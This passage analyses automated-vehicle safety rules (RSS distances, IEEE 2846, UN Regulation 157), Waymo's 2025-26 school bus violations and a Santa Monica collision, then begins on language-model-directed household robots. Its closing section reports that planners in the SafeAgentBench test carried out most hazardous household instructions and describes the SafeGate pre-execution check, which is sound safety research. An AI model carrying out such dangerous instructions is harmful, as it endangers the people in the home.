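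Let both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, own braking of 4 and front-car braking of 8. Then

*d* = 20 + 1 + 22² / 8 − 20² / 16 = 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres

The next table changes one value at a time:

| What changes | Required distance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.5 m |
| The rear car responds in half a second | 40.4 m |
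| The rear car can brake at 6 | 36.3 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 | 61.5 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 81.5 m |
| The front car is really travelling at 18 m/s | 61.3 m |

The required distance depends more on the rear car's brakes than on anything assumed about the front car. Most of the entries are assumptions that a developer has to justify, but the last is a measurement error. If the rear car measures the front car's speed as 20 metres per second when it is 18, it will keep a gap of 56.5 metres and classify it as safe, although the gap is almost 5 metres too short.

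A gap that is 5 metres too short does not always cause a crash. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 and everything else goes as badly as the formula allows, the rear car hits it at about 6 metres per second (23 km/h). If the rear car holds its speed during the response second instead of accelerating, it stops with more than 6 metres to spare. The formula combines several worst cases, so one wrong assumption often does no harm. Engineers can also allow for measurement error by entering the lowest plausible speed for the front car and subtracting the largest plausible error from the measured gap. The rear car then follows at a greater distance when its measurements are less certain.

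### The proper response and the other rules

No car can keep the required distance at every moment. When the front car slows from 20 to 18 metres per second, the required distance rises by almost 5 metres, and the rear car cannot make up the difference at once. RSS therefore defines the situation as dangerous whenever the gap is too small, and specifies a proper response. For the first second, the rear car may do anything except accelerate at more than 2 metres per second squared. After that, it must brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the gap is safe again. If it is standing still, it must not set off. The front car must also not brake harder than 8 metres per second squared.

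Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that follows this rule never hits the car in front, provided the rule's assumptions hold. The car starts from a safe gap. They define the safe distance so that, at the moment the gap becomes too small, the proper response is still just enough to prevent a collision. The response ends with either a safe gap or a standstill, and the same argument applies again from there.

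The proof covers two cars at a time, and the car obeys the strictest limit imposed by any of its neighbours. This works only because the limits never conflict. If the rule also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another.

The first of the five rules is not to hit the car in front. The second forbids reckless cutting in and uses a similar formula for the sideways distance. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, so the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. When a car swerves into a short gap, the two cars are already too close lengthways, so the swerving car must stop moving sideways.

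Under the third rule, a car must not insist on its right of way. A car with a green light has priority but must still brake for another car stuck in the junction if it has enough distance. The fourth rule requires care where visibility is limited, as at the delivery robot's blind corner. The fifth requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, even when someone else is at fault. A driver who sees the swerving car keep coming must therefore brake or move over.

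The rule has separate values for pedestrians. For someone standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a response time of half a second and 2 metres per second squared for both acceleration and braking. The person could then move 25 centimetres while responding and another 25 while stopping, so a car must be able to stay outside a 50-centimetre radius around them.

### A standard list of assumptions

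Whatever formula a company uses, it has to make assumptions about what other road users might do. Standard 2846, published by the engineering association IEEE in April 2022, lists the minimum assumptions that developers have to consider. The working group's overview (IEEE, 2022) defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

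The standard lists assumptions about each type of road user in a set of common driving situations. For a car following another road user, the assumption is a limit on how hard that road user brakes. If someone is also behind the car, the developer needs limits on that follower's response time and acceleration, and the least braking to expect from them. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the assumptions are their highest speed, fastest change of direction and response time. The standard also covers people and vehicles hidden behind a bus or a bend.

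The standard names these quantities but doesn't set their values, which can be difficult to choose. A literature review by the same group found average walking speeds of about 1.5 to 1.9 metres per second, a maximum of 4.6 for people crossing a junction unlawfully, and one running speed of 12.4, which is close to the fastest sprint on record. A pedestrian 3 metres from a car's path would reach it in 2 seconds at 1.5 metres per second, 0.65 seconds at 4.6 and 0.24 seconds at 12.4. A car designed to allow for the highest speed would have to drive very slowly past every pavement with people on it.

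One way to choose the limits is to apply the standard's method to recorded driving data, as Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) do. The data then supply the numbers in the environment model, although a limit taken from one city may not suit another. IEEE has since issued 3321-2024, a guide to applying the standard.

### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

United Nations Regulation 157 uses a human driver as its benchmark. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and controls its own speed on a motorway while the driver does something else but must take over on request. According to the UN treaty record, the regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties. The original version applied only at speeds up to 60 km/h.

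That version also sets a following distance, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces. It is the speed multiplied by a time gap that grows from 1 second at 7 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, where the distance is 26.7 metres. With the values from the first example, RSS would require about 44 metres at that speed. The shorter distance is enough if the car responds within 1.6 seconds without speeding up and then brakes as hard as the car in front. A fixed time gap is easy to check but leaves this assumption unstated, whereas a developer using the RSS formula has to state it.

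More broadly, the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains how the regulation determines which collisions are preventable. Engineers simulate a skilled and attentive human driver in the same situation. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the system must avoid it too. Otherwise, the system only has to make the collision less severe.

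The regulation does this for three types of event: another car cuts in, the car in front changes lane and reveals something slower, or the car in front brakes. In the original model for a cut-in, the driver starts to react when the other car has drifted 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 *g*, about 7.6 metres per second squared.

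Let *w* be the speed at which the automated car is closing on the one that cuts in, and assume that the other car holds its speed. The gradual build-up costs about as much distance as an extra delay of 0.3 seconds, so the simulated driver needs a gap of roughly

*d* = *w* × (0.4 + 0.75 + 0.3) + *w*² / (2 × 7.6)

At a closing speed of 8 metres per second, this is 11.6 + 4.2, or about 16 metres. A cut-in at 20 metres is preventable, so the automated car fails the test if it crashes. A cut-in at 12 metres is unpreventable, so the regulation excuses a crash. But a car that started to brake after half a second would need less than 11 metres and could avoid that crash.

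*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out that the word "preventable" implies an accepted residual risk. The regulation expects automated systems to prevent only some of the crashes that a competent driver could not prevent.

The line between the two classes also depends on how engineers describe the event. If the gap is 18 metres when the other car starts the drift that triggers a reaction and 14 metres half a second later, the two measurements fall on opposite sides of the 16-metre limit. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* finds that the influence of such choices varies with the type of event, the driver model and the pass criteria. Two laboratories could therefore reach different verdicts on the same car if they measure the gap at different moments.

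### How the models compare with real drivers

The simulated driver in the original regulation either does nothing or brakes fully. Careful drivers often slow down earlier, when they notice that a car in the next lane is catching up with a lorry. A driver who has reduced the closing speed from 8 to 5 metres per second needs a distance of about 9 metres instead of 16.

The Fuzzy Safety Model, designed by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, does this. Fuzzy logic lets the model treat a situation as partly dangerous and brake gently in proportion. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) compares it with RSS and the two models then in the regulation. Anticipation greatly reduced the number of crashes that counted as unpreventable, and the Fuzzy Safety Model classified situations best when checked against real traffic data.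 These results call for some caution because the researchers were evaluating their own model. The model went into the proposal to amend the regulation, and Annex 3 now describes two models of a competent and careful driver.

A later test compared both models with human drivers in 38 near-crashes, all cut-ins recorded in a large American study of everyday driving. The human driver had avoided a collision in each case. Researchers replayed the events in simulation with a model in place of the human. One model generally braked later than the human drivers had and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The other braked much earlier than most of the human drivers.

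If the late model is the benchmark for a competent driver, three crashes that ordinary motorists prevented would count as unpreventable under the regulation. The early model sets a stricter standard, but it may require braking for cars that drift slightly and never cut in. The sample favours the human drivers, though, because it contains only events in which they avoided a crash. A model might have avoided some of the crashes that people did not.

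### Proof, simulation and driving records

Engineers can check such a rule in three main ways, and each can reveal a different kind of mistake.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models the RSS following rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion, and proves that no collision occurs in the model. The researchers then turned the model into Python code in steps that preserve the proof, and ran the code in simulation. Monitors derived from the model reported whenever a simulated car moved in a way the model did not allow.

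A formal proof also exposes conditions that are easy to overlook. The distance formula assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Suppose a developer whose car has excellent brakes enters braking rates of 8 metres per second squared for the rear car and 4 for the front car, with both travelling at 20 metres per second, a response time of 1 second and no acceleration. The formula gives a negative number, so the required distance is zero. But the front car brakes for one second before the rear car responds, and the gap shrinks by 4 metres before their speeds are equal again, so two cars that start 3 metres apart would collide even though they satisfy the formula.

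Simulation checks whether a particular car's software follows the rule. The working group for IEEE 2846 suggests starting from the standard's situations and drawing speeds, braking and response times from within its limits, leaving out physically impossible combinations. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses simulations to estimate the probability that a skilled and attentive driver fails in such situations, instead of giving a single verdict. The estimate depends on the driver model, which the paper says needs further study.

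The rule for following another car is well suited to records of real traffic because checking it requires only the gap, the speeds and the accelerations. If a record shows that the gap fell to 50 metres at 20 metres per second, and that a second later the car was braking at 3 metres per second squared instead of the required 4, the car broke the rule even though nobody was hurt. Engineers can count thousands of such events without waiting for a crash.

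*Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) applied this kind of check to partly automated cars in live traffic. UN rules for assisted lane changes require a distance to the car approaching from behind, made up of the distance it closes while reacting and braking plus a time gap. If the car behind is 5 metres per second faster, reacts in 1 second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, and the rule adds a one-second gap at 25 metres per second, the required distance is

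*d* = 5 × 1 + 5² / (2 × 3) + 25 × 1 ≈ 34 metres

The researchers compared the actual distance with the distance given by the formula, simulated an attentive driver's response with the Fuzzy Safety Model, and measured how hard the driver behind braked. The last measurement is valuable because it requires no assumptions about that driver.

However, if a car's own sensors overestimate the speed of the car in front, its record will show a safe gap. Checks of this kind therefore also need independent measurements, like those from the corridor robot's ceiling camera.

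### Do worst cases make cars timid?

At 20 metres per second, a car takes 2.8 seconds to cover a gap of 56.5 metres. Many drivers would see a gap that long as room to move in. If cars are 5 metres long, a lane with gaps of 56.5 metres carries about 1,170 cars an hour, compared with about 1,740 with gaps of 36.3 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept the concern. Usefulness is one of their three goals, along with agreement with human judgement and ease of verification, so they reject the physical worst case. If a car had to allow for the one in front stopping instantly, it would have to treat every car as a stationary object. They instead choose reasonable limits and take advantage of better machines. A car that responds in half a second and can brake at 6 m/s² needs only 22 metres, a gap of 1.1 seconds.

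This helps on a dry road, but on a wet or icy one the car cannot brake at 6 m/s². The rule allows different values for different road conditions, but a car that misjudges the surface will use the wrong values and choose the wrong distance. Hard braking also moves some of the risk to the car behind, whose driver may need longer to respond.

### Do the chosen numbers decide who is to blame?

Under RSS, responsibility for a crash can depend on the limit chosen beforehand for how hard a front car may brake. For example, a driver brakes at 9 metres per second squared for a child, and an automated car that kept the RSS distance for a limit of 8 hits her car from behind. With that limit, she broke the rule, because a front car must not brake harder than the limit in a dangerous situation. With a limit of 10, the same distance was too short, and the automated car is responsible. The IEEE overview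 cites a German regulation that uses 10 for vehicles in front.

RSS makes this choice of values open to inspection. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, since they determine what every driver may assume about others. This is a good answer to the worry that a manufacturer will choose values that favour its own cars. A planner trained on examples contains similar assumptions, but nobody can inspect them directly.

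It is a weaker reply to the objection that a formula cannot settle what people owe each other. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS as a set of obligations and permissions, describes the difference between assertive and aggressive driving as social. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present their model as one interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. A court could still find that a driver who brakes for a child did nothing wrong. It seems safest to use the formula to decide whether a car followed its specification and to leave liability to the law.

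### What if the car misperceives the road?

The rules use the software's estimates of where road users are and what they will do, even when those estimates are wrong. In Tempe, the radar detected Elaine Herzberg when she was more than 100 metres away. With the values used above, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 81.5 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle. She had entered the road at a safe distance, so RSS would have required the car to brake even though it had priority. But Uber's software kept discarding her track and predicting that she would stay out of the car's lane. A perfect implementation of RSS using those predictions might not have braked either.

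IEEE states that standard 2846 does not cover perception or prediction errors, or guarantee the safety of the whole system. To address such errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent subsystems detect every object. They claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would then be enough to support a target of one fatality in a billion hours.

A rough calculation shows why the claim is attractive. If a subsystem makes no dangerous error in 100,000 hours, its error rate is probably below 3 in 100,000 per hour. At that rate, two independent subsystems would both fail in the same hour with a probability of about 0.00003², or roughly one in a billion. But this result depends heavily on independence. By the correlation formula for the corridor robot's repeated readings, a correlation of only 0.001 between the errors would make joint failures more than 30 times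 as likely. Fog, glare or a shared gap in the training data could easily cause a correlation that large, and 100,000 hours of data would not be enough to rule it out.

Engineers who rely on a proof of RSS therefore need separate evidence that the car's measurements are accurate enough.

### The law in 2026

Regulation 157 covers one function on one kind of road. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted general requirements for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations of this kind.

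Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, continuous monitoring once the cars are in use, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The cars must record safety-relevant data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that manufacturers must document a safety case for the entire driving task.

The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties with different legal effects. Under the 1958 agreement, countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Under that agreement, each country has to put the requirements through its own rule-making process. China is already preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements, according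 to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

The version under the 1958 agreement, draft Regulation 185, is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the UN (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, although UN News expected the regulation to take effect in about a month. The draft will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

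The new regulation keeps the competent and careful human driver as its standard of comparison. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers apply this standard by simulating a reference driver, specifying the behaviour expected of such a driver, or doing both. The guidance does not presume that either method is better, but manufacturers would have to explain their choice and account for national differences. They could presumably use RSS for part of this, but they would have to justify the response times and braking limits to the approval authority.

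## Robotaxis and school buses: what operating records revealed in 2025 and 2026

When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, its red lights flash and a stop sign swings out on an arm. Other drivers must then stop and stay stopped, because a child may be about to cross the road. In autumn 2025, videos showed driverless taxis breaking this rule in Atlanta and Austin. The taxis belonged to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

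### How the violations came to light

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street on the bus's right. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. The local television station WXIA-TV aired a video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus that month, according to Michigan Public (2025).

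The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an inquiry on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one media report of the problem and none from the manufacturer. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by then and were adding about two million a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

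The Atlanta case led Austin's school district to review video from its own buses, as Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports. The district's drivers had not reported any such incidents. By 20 November, the district had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six.

No car hit anyone, so a crash database would not have included these events. The bus cameras filmed them, but for weeks nobody in Austin had a reason to check the videos for Waymo cars.

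Waymo told NHTSA that its own field monitoring had identified a car that, on 22 September, slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. The date matches the Atlanta incident, but Waymo did not give the location in its report. Waymo may have known of the behaviour before the broadcast, but NHTSA opened its inquiry based on the television report.

### Why the cars drove on

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA on 10 December, explains the fault. Waymo's software includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. When a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on.

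These features had existed for some time without causing the problem. It appeared only with a software release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and as a result it determined more often that the car was in the way.

A decision table like the one for the York delivery robot could have included this case. The real state is a bus loading children, the belief is that the car is blocking a bus whose driver wants to move, and the options are to stay or go. An analyst would have marked "go" as hazardous for this combination. But the table would not have shown that the August release made the false belief more common. Waymo could have checked for that by running the new software on recordings of earlier bus encounters. The recall report does not mention whether it did.

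After the fix, avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over staying still for a bus with its signals on. This is better than correcting the predictions alone, because the car should now wait even if the software wrongly predicts what the bus will do. However, the car still has to detect that the signals are on.

Austin's count starts in the first week of classes in August, before the new release was widely deployed. Any violation from those first weeks probably had a cause other than that release.

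### Violations after the fix

Waymo installed the new software on its cars between 5 and 17 November. Austin ISD told the company in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November, that five of the 19 violations had happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that the updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The five violations do not prove that the fix failed, since some of the cars may not have received it yet.

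The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo recalled the software on all 3,067 affected cars, which already had the update, but kept them running. It considered its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

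Carrier Management notes that the district reported another violation on 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended. More followed on 12 and 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* describes another on 25 March.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had solved the problem. The agency did so because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The query will examine what caused the incidents and could lead to a finding that the remedy failed.

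Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A violation also leads to a citation only if someone notices it, identifies the car and issues a ticket.

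The fix could have reduced violations even if most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. For example, if there were 20 violations in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it (these numbers are invented), most would fall after the fix, although the weekly rate had dropped by about 60%. More people were also looking for violations after the fix, which may have raised the count. But continued violations show that the cars could still pass a loading bus, either because the original fault remained or because there was a second cause.

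### The wrong answer of 12 January

One later violation had a cause that the recall report did not describe. NTSB's preliminary account of it is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, a bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road in Austin. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out.

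1. An empty Waymo car travelling east stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a prompt to remote assistance, the staff who advise its driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
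6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

In Tempe, Uber's car did not slow down in response to its changing labels for Elaine Herzberg. Waymo's car did stop, and its software referred the uncertain case to a person, whose wrong answer turned a safe decision into a dangerous one.

In the York method's terms, this is the same hazardous scenario as in the recall, a car driving past a bus that is loading children, but the cause is different. A rule that puts staying still ahead of avoiding an obstruction does not help if the software accepts an answer that there is no active bus.

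#### Asking a better question

The prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. A "no" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. A worker who could not see the signals might also have chosen "no". Separate questions about the lights and the stop arms, with "cannot tell" as an option, would remove the ambiguity. The software should treat "cannot tell" as a reason to wait.

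The NTSB has not explained why the worker answered "no" or what images the worker saw. Flashing lights can be dark in a still image, so the worker would need video that covers at least one full flash cycle and clearly shows the stop arms. The video also has to be recent, because a bus can switch on its signals while the worker is deciding. Four vehicles had driven past by the time the worker replied, which might have suggested that the signals were off, but this is weak evidence because human drivers also pass school buses illegally.

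#### How much weight to give the answer

Even a careful worker's "no" should not always overrule the car's own sensors. Suppose that in 1,000 such cases the signals are on in 900 and off in 100, and that the worker gives the wrong answer once in 50 cases of either kind. The worker will answer "no" in 18 of the 900 cases with active signals and in 98 of the 100 cases without them. The probability that the signals are on after a "no" is therefore

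18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 16%

If passing an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when that probability is below about 1%. The worker's "no" would justify going only if the worker missed no more than about one in 900 active signals. A second worker who also answered "no" would bring the probability down to about 0.4%, but only if their errors were independent, which is unlikely if both looked at the same unclear picture.

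These numbers are invented, and the NTSB has not published the car's own estimate. The calculation shows that Waymo would have to measure how often workers are wrong in the cases they receive. Workers could be much more accurate on ordinary pictures of buses, because the software presumably sends them the unclear cases.

#### Waiting by default

Staying stopped is the natural default for a robotaxi at a school bus, because the law requires every driver to wait and any doubt usually ends when the bus retracts its arms and leaves. The car should stay where it is if the worker replies slowly, the picture is poor, or the worker's answer conflicts with the car's sensors. If a bus has broken down with its lights on, a second worker could review a longer video before anyone lets the car pass.

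The default also needs to remain in force after the answer. The stop arms were still out when the Waymo car set off, so it might have stopped again if it had kept checking its cameras. A month before this incident, NHTSA had asked in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) under what circumstances remote assistance may let a car pass a stopped bus. It also asked for video of any remote assistance and for documents on how Waymo designs the interface its workers use.

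### What Waymo's defence rests on

Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its cars "safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to Education Week (2026). Waymo told NHTSA that the fault behind the recall had caused no collisions, and that its pedestrian sensors were fully functional when its cars passed the buses. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes Waymo as claiming twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

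The lack of collisions is weak evidence that passing a bus was safe. The two school districts had documented 25 violations. If each had an 11% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 25, so we cannot rule out a risk that high. The true risk was probably far lower, since the cars could still brake for a child, but that depends on how well the sensors and brakes work, and 25 events are too few to confirm that the risk was low.

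The comparison with human drivers covers all kinds of streets and hours. A car can be much safer than people on average and still be worse than them around school buses, just as the corridor robot could have a good average but a high risk at night. A fairer comparison would use the same bus cameras to count how often Waymo cars and human drivers stop and how often they pass illegally. Five human drivers passed the bus on 12 January, so the human rate on that street may be high. Waymo's Safety Board, an internal committee, reviewed human drivers' rates of illegal passing before it decided on the recall, but the recall report gives no figures.

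### From counts to rates

Austin counted an average of 1.5 violations a week. Judging how well Waymo's cars handle school buses also requires the number of encounters. If the cars encountered 300 loading buses a week in the city, they passed one in 200 illegally, but if they encountered 3,000, they passed one in 2,000. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

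Peña's "thousands" of encounters covers the whole country and could include moving buses on the other side of the road, but it allows a rough check. With Austin's 1.5 violations a week, a rate below 1 in 10,000 would require more than 15,000 encounters a week. Unless "thousands" means at least that many, the rate in the autumn of 2025 was higher than 1 in 10,000, even when Austin's violations alone are divided by encounters in every city.

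#### How many encounters are enough

Suppose Waymo wanted to show that its cars pass fewer than one loading bus in 10,000. If the true rate is *p*, and encounters are independent, the probability of *n* encounters in a row without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *n* at 30,000, this is

0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A car with a rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would therefore have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record, which is what it means to claim a lower rate with 95% confidence. A clean record of 1,000 encounters would support only a claim that the rate is below about 1 in 330.

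Each violation raises the number of encounters needed. The last column assumes 3,000 encounters a week, an invented figure:

| Violations seen | Encounters needed to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Weeks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 16 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 21 |
| 5 | 105,000 | 35 |

The calculation also assumes that the encounters represent the streets where the cars will drive. Thousands of encounters at the same few bus stops would reveal little about how the cars respond to a bus stopped just around a bend.

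#### Why new software restarts the count

The August release shows why engineers cannot simply add up encounters from different software versions. Suppose the cars had met 100,000 loading buses without a violation before the release, then passed one in 500 with the new software. After another 1,000 encounters, the combined record would be about two violations in 101,000, or roughly 1 in 50,000. The new software's actual rate would be about a hundred times higher.

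The August update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and it caused the bus problem by affecting a feature that had worked before. This is a reason for a full restart after every update, even though many updates have nothing to do with buses. Engineers can recover some of the old evidence by running the new software on recorded encounters. Replay works fairly well here because the bus is standing still and will not react to the car. It can show that the new version would drive off too early, but it cannot include situations that no earlier car recorded. It also would have missed the error of 12 January unless the test included the remote worker.

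#### When a company should stop

A company can detect that its violation rate is too high much sooner than it can prove that the rate is low enough. At a target rate of 1 violation in 10,000 encounters, and with 3,000 encounters a week, the chance of two or more violations in a single week is under 4%. A second violation in one week would therefore be a good reason to suspect that the rate was above the target. Applied every week, this test would give a false alarm about once every 27 weeks, which seems tolerable if the company responds only by keeping cars away from school buses for a few days.

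Waymo took eight weeks from its first known event to the end of the rollout. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating while its cars are known to be breaking a traffic law. He points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars. It could also have kept the cars off streets with school bus stops during the hours when buses run. This would have inconvenienced some passengers, but much less than the shutdown the district demanded.

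The public may not get a rate from NHTSA's new query either. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post about the filing, reports that the agency marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. This time Waymo itself reported the collision to NHTSA the same day.

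NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The empty Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. It moved to the kerb only later, with directions from a remote worker, unlike the Cruise car that pulled over with a woman underneath it.

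Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 mph before the impact. A fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, according to the company's own model. Waymo said the difference demonstrated its system's "material safety benefit".

The difference is physically plausible. If both cars brake at 7 metres per second squared, the Waymo car only has to start braking about 0.3 seconds before the human driver to produce it. Computers can react that much faster than people, and a lower impact speed makes a serious injury less likely.

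However, the comparison takes the approach speed as given. The next table varies it. The reaction times, 0.7 seconds for the car and 1 second for the modelled driver, are invented but reproduce Waymo's two figures at 17 mph if the girl becomes visible about 9 metres ahead:

| Approach speed | Impact speed of the Waymo car | Impact speed of the modelled driver |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 15 mph | 20 mph |
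| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops in time | 8 mph |
| 13 mph | stops in time | stops in time |

The Waymo car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been traveling at 15 mph, and an ordinary attentive driver would have done so at 13 mph. The calculation doesn't account for a slower car also arriving a little later, when the girl might already have crossed. But it shows that a small reduction in speed can matter about as much as faster reactions.

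It is harder to settle whether a careful driver would have gone more slowly. A speed of 17 mph was well within the 25 mph limit at the point of impact, and many people might have driven faster. But the crash happened only about 40 feet (12 metres) after the end of a 15 mph zone, at drop-off time, beside a queue of cars that could hide a child. Some drivers would have slowed down before they saw anyone, which the simpler driver models in UN Regulation 157 do not account for. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) therefore examines whether the car used appropriate caution near the school, as well as how quickly it braked.

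The model also requires an assumption about when the human driver first notices the danger. A person might have reacted to an opening car door before the girl appeared in the gap, or might have been watching the stop sign and reacted late. Waymo's result depends on this assumption and on how hard the modeled driver brakes.

Independent engineers could test the claim if they had the car's speed and braking records, the video, and the model with its settings. They could run the model for a range of approach speeds and compare those speeds with how fast people drive on that street at drop-off time. NHTSA also asked how often Waymo's cars had driven through school zones, which would help show whether one injury is high or low for that amount of driving. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, apparently because they were redacted.

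## Household robots directed by language models: when to refuse and when to ask

Waymo's engineers knew in advance that their cars would meet school buses, but the designers of a household robot have no list of the situations it will face. Someone may ask the robot to warm up lunch, tidy a child's room or fetch a bottle from the fridge, in a home the designers have never seen. Many recent robots handle such requests with a language model, a program that learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model receives the request and a description of the scene and writes a plan, which other software turns into movements.

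The York team could analyse the office robot's decisions in advance because the robot had only four tasks. Part of the hazard analysis for a household robot can only be done once a request arrives, and planners have not done this part reliably. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test with 750 simulated household tasks, planners refused only 5 to 10% of the hazardous instructions.

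A robot can go wrong by misunderstanding a request or by correctly carrying out a dangerous one. If a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, "Put the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous, and the robot should ask which bowl the user means. If the user says "Put the metal bowl in the microwave", the robot should refuse because the request is clear but dangerous.

### Twelve places to look for a hazard

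Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, describe SafeGate, a system that examines each request before the planner receives it. A language model looks for hazards at three levels, using first only the words of the command, then also the scene, and finally also the information the robot has about the person it serves.

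At each level the model checks for four kinds of hazard. Physical hazards can injure people or damage objects, and psychological hazards can frighten people or invade their privacy. Operational hazards arise when a task exceeds what the robot can do safely. Consequential hazards are dangers that remain after the robot has finished the task. The team adapted these categories from two standards, ISO 13482 for personal care robots and ISO 12100 for machinery. Those standards define a hazard as any potential source of harm, such as a hot surface, so the word covers more here than the robot's own states and behaviour.

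One of the paper's sample commands is "bring the hot coffee to my daughter". The entries in this matrix for it are invented:

| Level | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
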